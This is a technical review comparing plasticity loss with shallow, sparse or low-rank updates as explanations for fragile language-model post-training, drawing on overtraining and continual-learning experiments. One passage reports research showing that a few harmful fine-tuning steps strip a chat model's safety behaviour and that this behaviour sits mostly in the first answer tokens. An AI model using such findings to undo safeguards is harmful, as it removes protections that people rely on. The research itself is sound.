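# Sparse and low-rank updates versus plasticity loss as explanations of fragile language-model post-training

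## Two explanations for why post-trained models are fragile

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the text predictor into a product that answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in AI capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

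Post-training has two well-known weaknesses: it can damage skills the model already had, and the behaviour it adds can be removed with little effort. Researchers explain this fragility in two ways. One explanation is plasticity loss, meaning that long training has reduced the network's ability to learn, so later training works poorly. The other is that the network still learns well, but post-training changes it only slightly, in a few weights, a few directions or the first few words of its answers, which makes the change easy to undo. If plasticity loss is the cause, developers should look for the fault in the earlier training or repair the weights before training further. If the change is too slight, they should train for a deeper one.

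### What training does to the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a matrix and passes the result on. In a model with seven billion weights, one such matrix may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights.

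Training consists of many repeated gradient steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are poor. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in those directions. The gradient is the list of these directions and their strengths, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move. The update from a training stage is the weights after the stage minus the weights before it.

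Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer, so the loss falls as this probability rises. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead samples several answers of its own to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the loss as −A(x, y) log π(y | x), where the advantage A is the answer's reward relative to other answers to the same prompt.

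The two formulas look alike, but in SFT the answer y comes from an outside source, while in RL it is on-policy, meaning the model being trained has just sampled it. RL also makes poor answers less likely, because they have a negative advantage, and SFT has no equivalent. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between imitating an expert's answers and learning from the model's own.

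Preference methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) push the probability of one answer up and that of another down, as RL does, but take both answers from a fixed set of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts DPO as RL, so it is worth checking which methods a claim about "RL" covers.

### Forgetting, reversal and poor learning

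"Fragile" can mean at least three things, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

Forgetting is a drop in skills that the model had before the new training. Researchers usually measure it with tests unrelated to the new task. For example, they might train a model on chemistry questions and then check whether its common-sense reasoning or programming has got worse. But a lower score does not prove that the skill is gone. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that such drops often reflect a loss of "task alignment", meaning how well the model applies its knowledge to a given task, rather than a loss of the knowledge itself.

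In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact in both. They then trained it only on new people, whose facts were chosen to overlap with set B but not set A. Recall of A collapsed early on, then partly recovered as the model mastered the new facts, although nothing from A reappeared in the training data. After that, it declined slowly for good. The recovery can only have come from knowledge that outlasted the collapse. Anyone who had tested the model only at its lowest point would have concluded that it had lost set A altogether.

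Reversal is the undoing of a trained behaviour by a small later change to the weights or the context. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that six gradient steps on harmful examples raised a safety-trained chat model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9%. One could also call this forgetting, since the model loses something it learned earlier, but a separate term distinguishes losses caused by such small changes. Six steps do not erase what a model learns over months of pretraining, so a behaviour that disappears that quickly must be less firmly established than the model's other skills.

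A network that has lost plasticity learns new material poorly. One test takes two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the same training run, one early and one late, and trains both on the same unfamiliar data for the same number of steps. If the late checkpoint ends up worse at the new material or learns it more slowly, it has lost plasticity. The test does not measure retention of old skills, which is a separate property. A network can remember everything it has learned and still be nearly unable to learn more. It can also learn each new task easily while completely forgetting the old ones.

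### Plasticity loss and its history

Plasticity loss is a decline, caused by earlier training, in how well a network learns new data under a fixed training budget. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, work with essentially this definition. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, had earlier put it into a formula. Start from the weights θₜ at some moment t in training. Draw a new task at random from a family of tasks, run the optimiser on it for a set number of steps (2,000 in their experiments), and record the final loss. Average this over many tasks and subtract it from a fixed baseline b:

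P(θₜ) = b − (average final loss after training from θₜ)

Loss of plasticity is the drop from P(θ₀), at the start of training, to P(θₜ). The baseline cancels in this difference, so the difficulty of the test task does not matter as long as it stays the same. Lyle and colleagues used targets generated by a randomly initialised network, which are close to noise, so that what the tested network had already learned would not help it fit them.

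Work on language models tends to use real tasks. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, fine-tune a pretrained model on a task and measure its plasticity by its final score on that task. This is closer to what a developer cares about, but the score doesn't separate what the model learned during fine-tuning from what it already knew. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that studies also differ in what they mean by learning "worse". In some, the network can no longer fit its training data, while in others it fits the data but does poorly on new examples.

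Psychologists described loss of plasticity around the turn of the century, before deep learning. Most later work cites *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which demonstrated the effect in continual learning, where one network is trained on a long succession of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two classes, such as cats and houses, from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a falling score had to mean that the network was learning less well. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates it did worse.

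In a second test, they added image classes five at a time and compared the network with one retrained from scratch at every stage. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100. Repeatedly resetting a tiny number of little-used units to random values avoided this damage and kept the network's ability to learn steady.

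These experiments do not transfer directly to post-training. Their networks went through thousands of abrupt task changes, whereas a language model goes through a handful of training stages. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur when there are few tasks.

Researchers suspect three main causes of plasticity loss. Inactive units output almost nothing for any input, so they receive almost no gradient and their weights stop changing. As weights grow, a training step of a given length changes them proportionally less. *SingularClip* (2026) describes this as a decay of the effective learning rate in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. With sharper curvature, the loss rises and falls more steeply around the current weights, so a step of the usual length overshoots.

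No single proposed cause fully explains plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues tested weight size and inactive units, among other properties, and could not attribute plasticity loss to any one of them; they favoured curvature as the explanation. But *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that resetting parts of a network works better than smoothing the loss surface, even though the resets leave curvature much higher, so sharpness cannot be the only mechanism. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to directions in which the loss surface has lost its curvature. This is nearly the opposite of the sharpness explanation, though a surface can steepen in one direction while flattening in many others. Because the causes are unsettled, large weights or inactive units in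 a post-trained model only hint at plasticity loss. Showing that it has occurred requires training the model on something new and measuring how well it learns.

### Five measures of a small update

The rival explanation is that post-training makes a shallow update, and "shallow" has no content until one says by which measure.

One measure is the share of weights that changed. Update sparsity is the share that stayed the same:

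sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights)

The number of weights counted as changed depends on the test for equality. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. The choice of test can matter a good deal because they worked with bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits.

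The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which training changed a matrix. In a rank-1 update, every column is a multiple of the same column, so all the changes follow one pattern, however many entries changed. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that uses relatively few computing resources, limits rank by freezing the original weights and learning an added low-rank matrix. In the plasticity literature, falling rank means that a layer produces less varied signals, which does not indicate the rank of an update. Low-rank changes can have large effects. For example, Palit and colleagues restored forgotten facts in a pretrained language model by removing one direction from each weight update.

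The size of an update is the total distance that the weights moved, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is the most obvious measure, but it can be misleading because the same distance may be harmless in one network and very damaging in another. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that changes of equal size did more damage to models with longer pretraining.

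The change in outputs ignores the weights and asks how differently the model now behaves. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. Suppose a model used to open its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "Sorry" 10% of the time, and after training the odds are even. The divergence of the old distribution from the new is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swap the two distributions and it comes to about 0.51. So the order matters, and so does the choice of prompts, because a model can change a lot on mathematics problems and hardly at all on letters of complaint. Shenfeld and colleagues put the old model first and average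 over prompts from the new task.

Finally, computing the KL divergence separately at each token position shows where in an answer the change falls. Qi and colleagues did this for safety-trained models and found most of the difference in the first few tokens.

An update can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Sparsity and rank are the pair that people most easily confuse, and two 4 by 4 matrices are enough to pull them apart:

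```
identity        all ones
1 0 0 0         1 1 1 1
0 1 0 0         1 1 1 1
0 0 1 0         1 1 1 1
0 0 0 1         1 1 1 1
```

As an update to 16 weights, the 4×4 identity matrix leaves 12 unchanged, so it is 75% sparse, but its rank is 4, the highest possible, because its four columns are linearly independent. The 4×4 matrix of ones changes every weight, so its sparsity is zero, and its rank is 1 because all its columns are the same. Size can also change independently of sparsity and rank. The identity has size 2 and the matrix of ones has size 4, but halving every entry in the matrix of ones makes the two sizes equal without changing its sparsity or rank.

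An update's effect on a layer's output also depends on the input. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the matrix of ones adds nothing to the output, while the identity adds the input itself. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the matrix of ones adds 4 to every entry of the output, and the identity adds 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues examined published RL-trained models and found that the updates left most weights unchanged but were almost full rank. We therefore can't infer from an update's sparsity that it is low-rank or that it barely affects behaviour.

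### What each explanation predicts

Plasticity loss and shallow updates lead to different expectations in three kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Plasticity loss | Shallow update |
|---|---|---|
| Train on an unfamiliar task with a fixed budget | Slower or worse learning than from a less-trained checkpoint | No slowdown |
| Allow a larger update | Little improvement, because the starting weights are the obstacle | Better learning and behaviour that is harder to undo, often with more forgetting |
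| Retrain a skill that seems lost | Slow return, much like learning something new | Fast return, in far fewer steps than learning something new |

Of the three tasks, the unfamiliar one measures learning ability most clearly, provided that it really is unfamiliar. If the later checkpoint has already learned more about the subject, that advantage can hide a decline in its ability to learn.

Allowing a larger update is harder to interpret because a developer can do it by raising the rank limit in LoRA, dropping a penalty on KL divergence, training for longer or raising the learning rate. An improvement from a higher learning rate would be compatible with plasticity loss, because if a network learns slowly because its weights have grown, bigger steps partly make up for that. This is less of a problem when the developer lifts a limit on rank or KL divergence.

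The fast return of a lost skill is good evidence that the skill was still in the network. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around old capabilities, which can come back after a few gradient steps. A fast return is weaker evidence against plasticity loss, because reviving a half-present skill may need so little learning that a network with poor plasticity might still manage it. The speed of the return is informative only when compared with how long the same network takes to learn a comparable skill that it never had.

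Both explanations can be true of the same model, because plasticity is a property of the weights from which training starts, while shallowness describes the change that training makes to them. A loss of plasticity might also cause the update to be shallow.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, report a case that looks like this. They trained a model with four billion weights on the same mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes, then trained both versions with RL. Before RL, the two versions scored almost the same on a mathematics test (15.2 and 15.8). During RL, the version with 32 passes had much larger gradients, yet its weights moved less and its performance improved less. The poor learning points to lost plasticity, but someone who measured only the size of the RL update might have concluded just that the update was shallow.

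Even here, another cause is possible. Entropy, which measures how much a model's token choices vary, was only 0.024 in the heavily trained version, compared with 0.184 in the other. RL works by comparing a model's own answers, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time provides little to compare, whatever the condition of its weights. Training both versions on unfamiliar SFT examples would help separate the two causes, because SFT supplies the answers and doesn't depend on the model to vary its own.

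## Checkpoints that fine-tune worse after longer pretraining

Pretraining is by far the longest training a language model goes through. If long training reduces a network's ability to learn, post-training should work less well from a late pretraining checkpoint than from an early one. Springer and colleagues found cases of this and named the effect catastrophic overtraining. Beyond a certain number of tokens, more pretraining makes a model better before its weights are changed but worse afterward.

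Small models are cheap to run, which gives developers a reason to pretrain them for a very long time. Roughly 20 tokens per weight makes the most efficient use of training compute, but Meta trained the eight-billion-weight Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight.

### The drop in OLMo-1B

OLMo-1B is an open model with about one billion weights, and its developers released checkpoints from all stages of its pretraining. Springer and colleagues gave six of them the same instruction tuning, which is SFT on example answers to users' requests. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the rate that did best on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers.

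Before instruction tuning, the model's scores rose throughout pretraining. But after instruction tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on general benchmarks such as ARC, a set of science questions. Its scores were about the same as those of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

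The results were different when the checkpoints were trained to answer questions about images. Image scores kept improving with longer pretraining, but scores on some text benchmarks fell. The late checkpoints learned the new task well but lost more of their old skills.

Springer and colleagues saw no such drop in models with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may reach the turning point later. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight, and a model seven times as large would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. It is an open question whether this ratio determines when the decline starts.

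Springer and colleagues point out that the OLMo-1B comparison also has a flaw. All the checkpoints come from a single run, during which the learning rate was falling. Later checkpoints had therefore seen more text and reached a lower learning rate, and either difference could explain the result.

### Adding noise to the weights

To remove this flaw, they pretrained their own small models, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run so that all the models finished at the same rate. The longest run of the 30-million-weight model used more than 4,000 tokens per weight.

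Their simplest test involved no further training. They added random noise to the finished weights θ:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance γ²Σ

Σ describes how widely the weights in each layer varied at random initialisation. It makes the noise larger in layers that start with larger weights, but it doesn't depend on how long the model trained. For a given γ, every model therefore received noise of the same typical size.

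They then measured perplexity on held-out web text from C4, the collection they had used for pretraining. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity, meaning that a weight change of a fixed size does more damage as the number of pretraining tokens grows.

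Combined with the steady improvement of the untouched model, this can produce a U-shaped curve. Let B(T) be the perplexity of a model after T tokens of pretraining, and D(T, γ) the amount that noise of strength γ adds. The perplexity after the noise is

P(T, γ) = B(T) + D(T, γ)

B falls quickly at first and then slowly, while D keeps rising. P falls as long as another token lowers B by more than it raises D. It reaches its minimum where the two rates are equal, and after that it rises. Stronger noise makes D climb faster, so the minimum comes earlier. With weak enough noise, it may lie beyond the longest run that anyone has tried. (Springer and colleagues call this minimum the "inflection point", which is not how the term is used in calculus.)

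Progressive sensitivity alone does not guarantee a U-shaped curve in P. If D levelled off before B did, longer pretraining would always help. In these runs, D overtook B and P began to rise.

### Fine-tuning at fixed and tuned learning rates

Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that help with a task, rather than in random directions as noise does. The small models might therefore have withstood fine-tuning better than noise, so Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned them on ten datasets, including mathematics problems, Python code and several classification tasks.

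The first fine-tuning experiments used the same learning rate for every model. The distance that the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and depended little on the length of pretraining, so fixing the learning rate roughly fixed the size of the change. As in the noise test, fine-tuning raised C4 perplexity more the longer the model had been pretrained, and the turning point came earlier in pretraining at higher learning rates. At high learning rates, perplexity on the new task itself sometimes also fell and then rose as pretraining got longer.

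A developer would not keep the learning rate fixed, however. If a heavily pretrained model is more sensitive, smaller steps might avoid the damage and still teach the task. Springer and colleagues therefore chose the best learning rate for each model and task, from 27 values, by performance on the new task. They report these results for six tasks:

| New task | Did long pretraining eventually hurt the new task? | Did it eventually hurt C4 perplexity? |
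|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | No | Yes |
| StarCoder (Python code) | No | Yes |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | No | No |
| MR (whether a film review is favourable) | No | Yes |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | Yes | Yes |
| TREC (what kind of answer a question calls for) | Yes | No |

The effect of longer pretraining on fine-tuning depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the model's extra sensitivity, and performance keeps improving on both the new task and the old skills. If it falls slowly, the new task may still benefit while the old skills suffer. If it stays the same, both eventually get worse. A learning rate below the best one can protect the old skills, but the model then learns the new task less well.

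### A linear network with the same turning point

Springer and colleagues also proved that this turn occurs in a two-layer linear network. Its output is W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are d × d weight matrices. Pretraining fits W₁W₂ to a fixed matrix A by minimising the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

Any such matrix can be broken down into d independent patterns, each with a strength σ called a singular value. Springer and colleagues call these strengths features. Earlier work showed that when its initial weights are very small, this network learns the features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Longer pretraining therefore adds progressively weaker features.

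Now add independent noise with variance γ² to every weight. When the network has fully learned the first n features and none of the others, its expected loss is

Σ_{i>n} σᵢ² + 2dγ² Σ_{i≤n} σᵢ + d³γ⁴

The first sum is the error from the features that the network has not yet learned. The second is the price of the ones it has learned. Each of these has a strength of √σᵢ in both layers, so noise in one layer is multiplied by √σᵢ in the other, which adds an expected squared error of dγ²σᵢ per layer. The last term comes from noise multiplied by noise and is the same for every n. Subtracting the loss with n − 1 features from the loss with n gives the effect of learning the nth:

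change in perturbed loss = (2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

Springer and colleagues state this as a lower bound, but their proof gives equality in the idealised case where the network has learned each feature either fully or not at all.

Take d = 10 and γ = 0.1. Then 2dγ² = 0.2, and the effect of learning a feature depends on which side of 0.2 its strength lies:

| Feature strength σ | Gain without noise | Added cost of noise | Net change in loss |
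|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.00 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Features weaker than 0.2 still improve the clean network but make the noisy one worse. The network learns the strongest features first, so once it passes this threshold, every further feature raises the noisy network's loss. Doubling the noise to γ = 0.2 moves the threshold to 0.8, so the loss starts rising much earlier, as it did in the experiments. But the harm in this example is small, because no feature can add more than 0.01 to the loss, while the strongest one removes 0.80. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why the loss can start rising than how large the later damage is.

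A second theorem replaces the noise with fine-tuning on a new task, which has the same features at different strengths. Suppose a feature has strength 0.1 in the pretraining task and 0.5 in the new one. If pretraining stops before the network learns this feature, its absence adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the pretraining loss. If the network does learn it, fine-tuning moves it to 0.5, and the feature then adds (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16, which is worse for the old task than never learning it. In the idealised case, this happens whenever the feature is more than twice as strong in the new task as in the old one.

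Regularisation, here a penalty of λ times the squared distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained networks, limits the damage by stopping each feature at a weighted average of its old and new strengths. With λ = 1, the feature in the example stops at 0.3, which leaves an error of 0.04 on each task. With λ = 3, it stops at 0.2. The error on the old task falls to 0.01, the same as if the network had never learned the feature, but the error on the new task rises to 0.09. A stronger penalty therefore delays the turning point but always makes the network worse at the new task.

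In the same model, a feature that is absent at the end of pretraining stays absent during fine-tuning, because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the other layer, which is zero in that direction. Fine-tuning without a penalty can bring the error on the new task to zero if the network has already learned the weak feature, but otherwise an error of 0.5² = 0.25 remains. Longer pretraining of the linear network therefore increases forgetting but improves the learning of new tasks, which is the opposite of plasticity loss, so the theorem cannot account for the worse results on RTE and TREC.

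### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

Other experiments have since found the same growing sensitivity. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in models with 20 to 150 million weights, trained on up to 192 billion tokens. Springer co-wrote that paper, so it is not a fully independent check. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In MultiBERT, an older language model, the checkpoint after two million steps had lower test accuracy than much earlier ones.

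The main dispute is about the cause. Watts and colleagues start from an approximation for small updates:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights moved)² × (curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction)

If the distance stays the same, greater sensitivity must come from greater curvature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that curvature rises mainly because developers lower the learning rate during pretraining, and that the number of tokens alone does not explain the rise.

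The argument rests on how gradient descent behaves in a valley. Suppose the loss is ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. A step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights leave the valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of steep valleys where a lower one would let it settle. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit on curvature tenfold. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so this limit is only a rough guide for them.

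Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate gradually, so the effect of lowering it is hard to separate from the effect of training on more text. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, is more informative because its developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of its checkpoints by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints, forgetting jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

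The controlled runs of Springer and colleagues all ended with a learning rate of zero, but the longer ones still produced more sensitive models, so the final learning rate cannot be the whole cause. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, which gives the weights more time to settle into steep valleys. Both sets of results would make sense if extra tokens make models more sensitive mainly while the learning rate is low.

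Experiments that changed the learning-rate schedule provide stronger evidence. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with one and eight billion weights using several schedules. A constant learning rate left the larger model 0.8 points worse on average than the best decaying schedule before SFT, but 1.1 points better after it. When the smaller model was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the constant rate left it 1.5 points worse before SFT and 0.7 points better after. Models pretrained with decaying schedules ended with two to three times the sharpness of those pretrained at a constant rate. The gains are modest, and Yano and colleagues compared schedules at the same number of tokens, so their results do not show whether a constant learning rate would prevent overtraining altogether.

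Watts and colleagues also reduced sharpness directly, with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, this method moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low even when the weights shift a little. In a model with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code then raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, at the same loss on code. They also applied the method to OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, during a final 50 billion tokens of training. The model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics and 35% less after instruction tuning, but no less after training on music data.

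Curvature at the starting point helps identify the more fragile checkpoint, but it poorly predicts how much that checkpoint's loss will rise. When Springer and colleagues made large changes to the weights, the loss rose well above what the curvature predicted, whereas Watts and colleagues usually found it below the prediction.

### Old skills and new tasks

Most of the evidence for catastrophic overtraining concerns forgetting. A rise in C4 perplexity after fine-tuning means the model has become worse at something it could already do. This is especially clear in the noise experiments, because adding noise teaches the model nothing and so cannot reveal a decline in its ability to learn. Watts and colleagues found the same kind of damage when they rounded the weights to four bits, which also involves no learning. Rounding hurt the models with the longest pretraining most.

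The results on RTE and TREC look more like plasticity loss. The models had the same fine-tuning data and choice of learning rates, yet those with very long pretraining did worse on the new task. TREC is the clearer case because C4 perplexity did not turn upwards there, which makes general damage to the model's knowledge of language a less likely explanation. On RTE, the model may have done worse because fine-tuning damaged language skills that the task needs. The same doubt applies to the AlpacaEval drop in OLMo-1B, since a model that has forgotten facts will also write worse answers.

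Even TREC is limited evidence, because it is one classification task, tested on very small models and scored by perplexity on held-out examples. That score doesn't show whether the late checkpoints fitted the training examples poorly, or fitted them but generalised poorly.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues consider the work by Springer and colleagues the most comprehensive study of plasticity loss in language models, while noting that it uses the name "overtraining". Their definition of plasticity loss excludes forgetting, so only the results on the new tasks qualify. Springer and colleagues instead discuss plasticity loss as related work and say that research on it had largely overlooked the growing sensitivity of old skills.

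Rofin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, describing overtrained models as more plastic, meaning quicker both to pick up new features and to lose old ones. They compared how much each fine-tuning step changed the model's internal signals with how much it lowered the loss. The signals changed in proportion to the step size, but the loss improved with diminishing returns, so reaching the same loss in larger steps disturbed more of what the model had already learned. Starting from a later checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate. But they measured loss on the fine-tuning examples and deliberately did not study performance on new ones, so their results do not contradict the decline on TREC.

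If the late checkpoints really had become poor learners, changing how fine-tuning begins should not help much. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, tested this with OLMo-1B checkpoints and two instruction-tuning datasets, Anthropic-HH and Tulu. With ordinary fine-tuning they saw the same decline as Springer and colleagues. They then replaced the sudden switch to new data with a gradual one, training on a mixture of the two losses:

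(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × instruction-tuning loss

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then stays there. With this change, performance held steady or improved as pretraining got longer, and the best result on Tulu came from the final checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained one. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also reduced the decline.

This is difficult to reconcile with a general loss of learning ability in OLMo-1B, because the starting weights were the same and the last checkpoint could still produce the best instruction-tuned model. The gradual switch needs extra computation at the start, so the training budgets were not strictly equal, and Patil and colleagues did not repeat the RTE and TREC tests. Still, in the best-known example of catastrophic overtraining, the problem seems to be how much an abrupt change of training data destroys.

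## Measuring lost learning ability directly in language models

The overtraining experiments rarely separate poor learning of a new task from damage to older skills. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested learning ability directly by training language models on one language after another and checking at intervals how well each model could learn a language it had never seen.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

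They used eight models with between 5 and 314 million weights, excluding the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, that table holds most of the weights in a small model, so the "5M" model has 54 million weights in total.

The models trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, with 5 billion tokens of each. After each 40-billion-token cycle, training returned to English with a new sample of text. The experiment ran for up to 48 cycles, or 1.9 trillion tokens.

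At the end of each cycle, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They measured the copy's loss on separate Vietnamese text every 95 steps, about 100 times. They then discarded the copy and continued to the next cycle with the original model, which was never trained on Vietnamese.

Dohare and colleagues could score each new task as it arrived because their image tasks were equally hard on average. Languages differ in difficulty, and from the second cycle on, a model has already trained on all eight, so a good score might only reflect that earlier training. Vietnamese stays equally unfamiliar throughout. It is also the only Austroasiatic language in the experiment, which limits how much training on the other eight can help a model learn it.

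The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of validation loss during the Vietnamese training, and lower is better. If two copies finish with the same loss but one gets there in half the time, the faster one has the smaller area. The AUC also depends on where the curve starts, so a model gains if the other languages have already taught it something useful. To compare models of different sizes, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues calculated the change since the first cycle:

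change after cycle k = 100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

A positive number means that the model now learns Vietnamese less efficiently than it did after one cycle.

They also reset the optimiser, AdamW, at the start of every task. AdamW sets the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients and their squares. When the language changes, these averages still reflect the old one and can make the first steps unstable. Clearing them means that any decline must come from the weights themselves.

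In each task, the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. A falling learning rate, which Rofin and colleagues blame for much of the damage from overtraining, therefore cannot explain a decline in these runs.

All eight models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, though the larger ones improved at first. The 5M and 12M models got worse from the first cycle. The 53M model's AUC initially improved, falling by about 0.5%, and the 314M model's fell by more than 1.5%, which suggests that the other languages helped for a while.

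These changes are small. In a side experiment with the three smallest models, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on one language before Vietnamese, and the choice of that language alone changed the AUC by up to 2%, with English helping most. They therefore always ran the main test after Russian, so that the preceding language could not distort the comparison between cycles.

Abrupt changes of language are unusual in real pretraining, so the researchers also trained the three smallest models on a steady mixture of all eight languages. These models declined too, so abrupt changes cannot be the whole cause. After 475 billion tokens, the 27M model was worse at learning Vietnamese than at its first test. When the languages came one at a time, it reached that point after 320 billion. The comparison is rough because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in the mixed run and after 40 billion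 in the other. Both totals are extreme for a model this small. Even 320 billion tokens is more than 11,000 per weight, while Llama-3-8B was trained on fewer than 1,900 per weight.

### Predicting when the decline begins

The decline begins at the lowest point of each model's AUC curve. To locate this point more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added tests after Chinese and German, which affect Vietnamese about as much as Russian does, and smoothed the results over three tests at a time.

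| Model | Onset (language tasks) | Onset (tokens) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12M | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27M | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39M | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53M | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83M | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106M | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314M | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

They fitted a power law to these eight points:

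T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of tasks before the decline begins and P is the number of weights outside the embedding table. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling P multiplies T by only 2^0.8269, or about 1.77.

For a model with one billion weights, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million. Multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. For seven billion weights, the same calculation gives about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both figures fit the earlier results on overtraining, in which OLMo-1B got worse after more than 2 trillion tokens and seven-billion-weight models showed no consistent decline.

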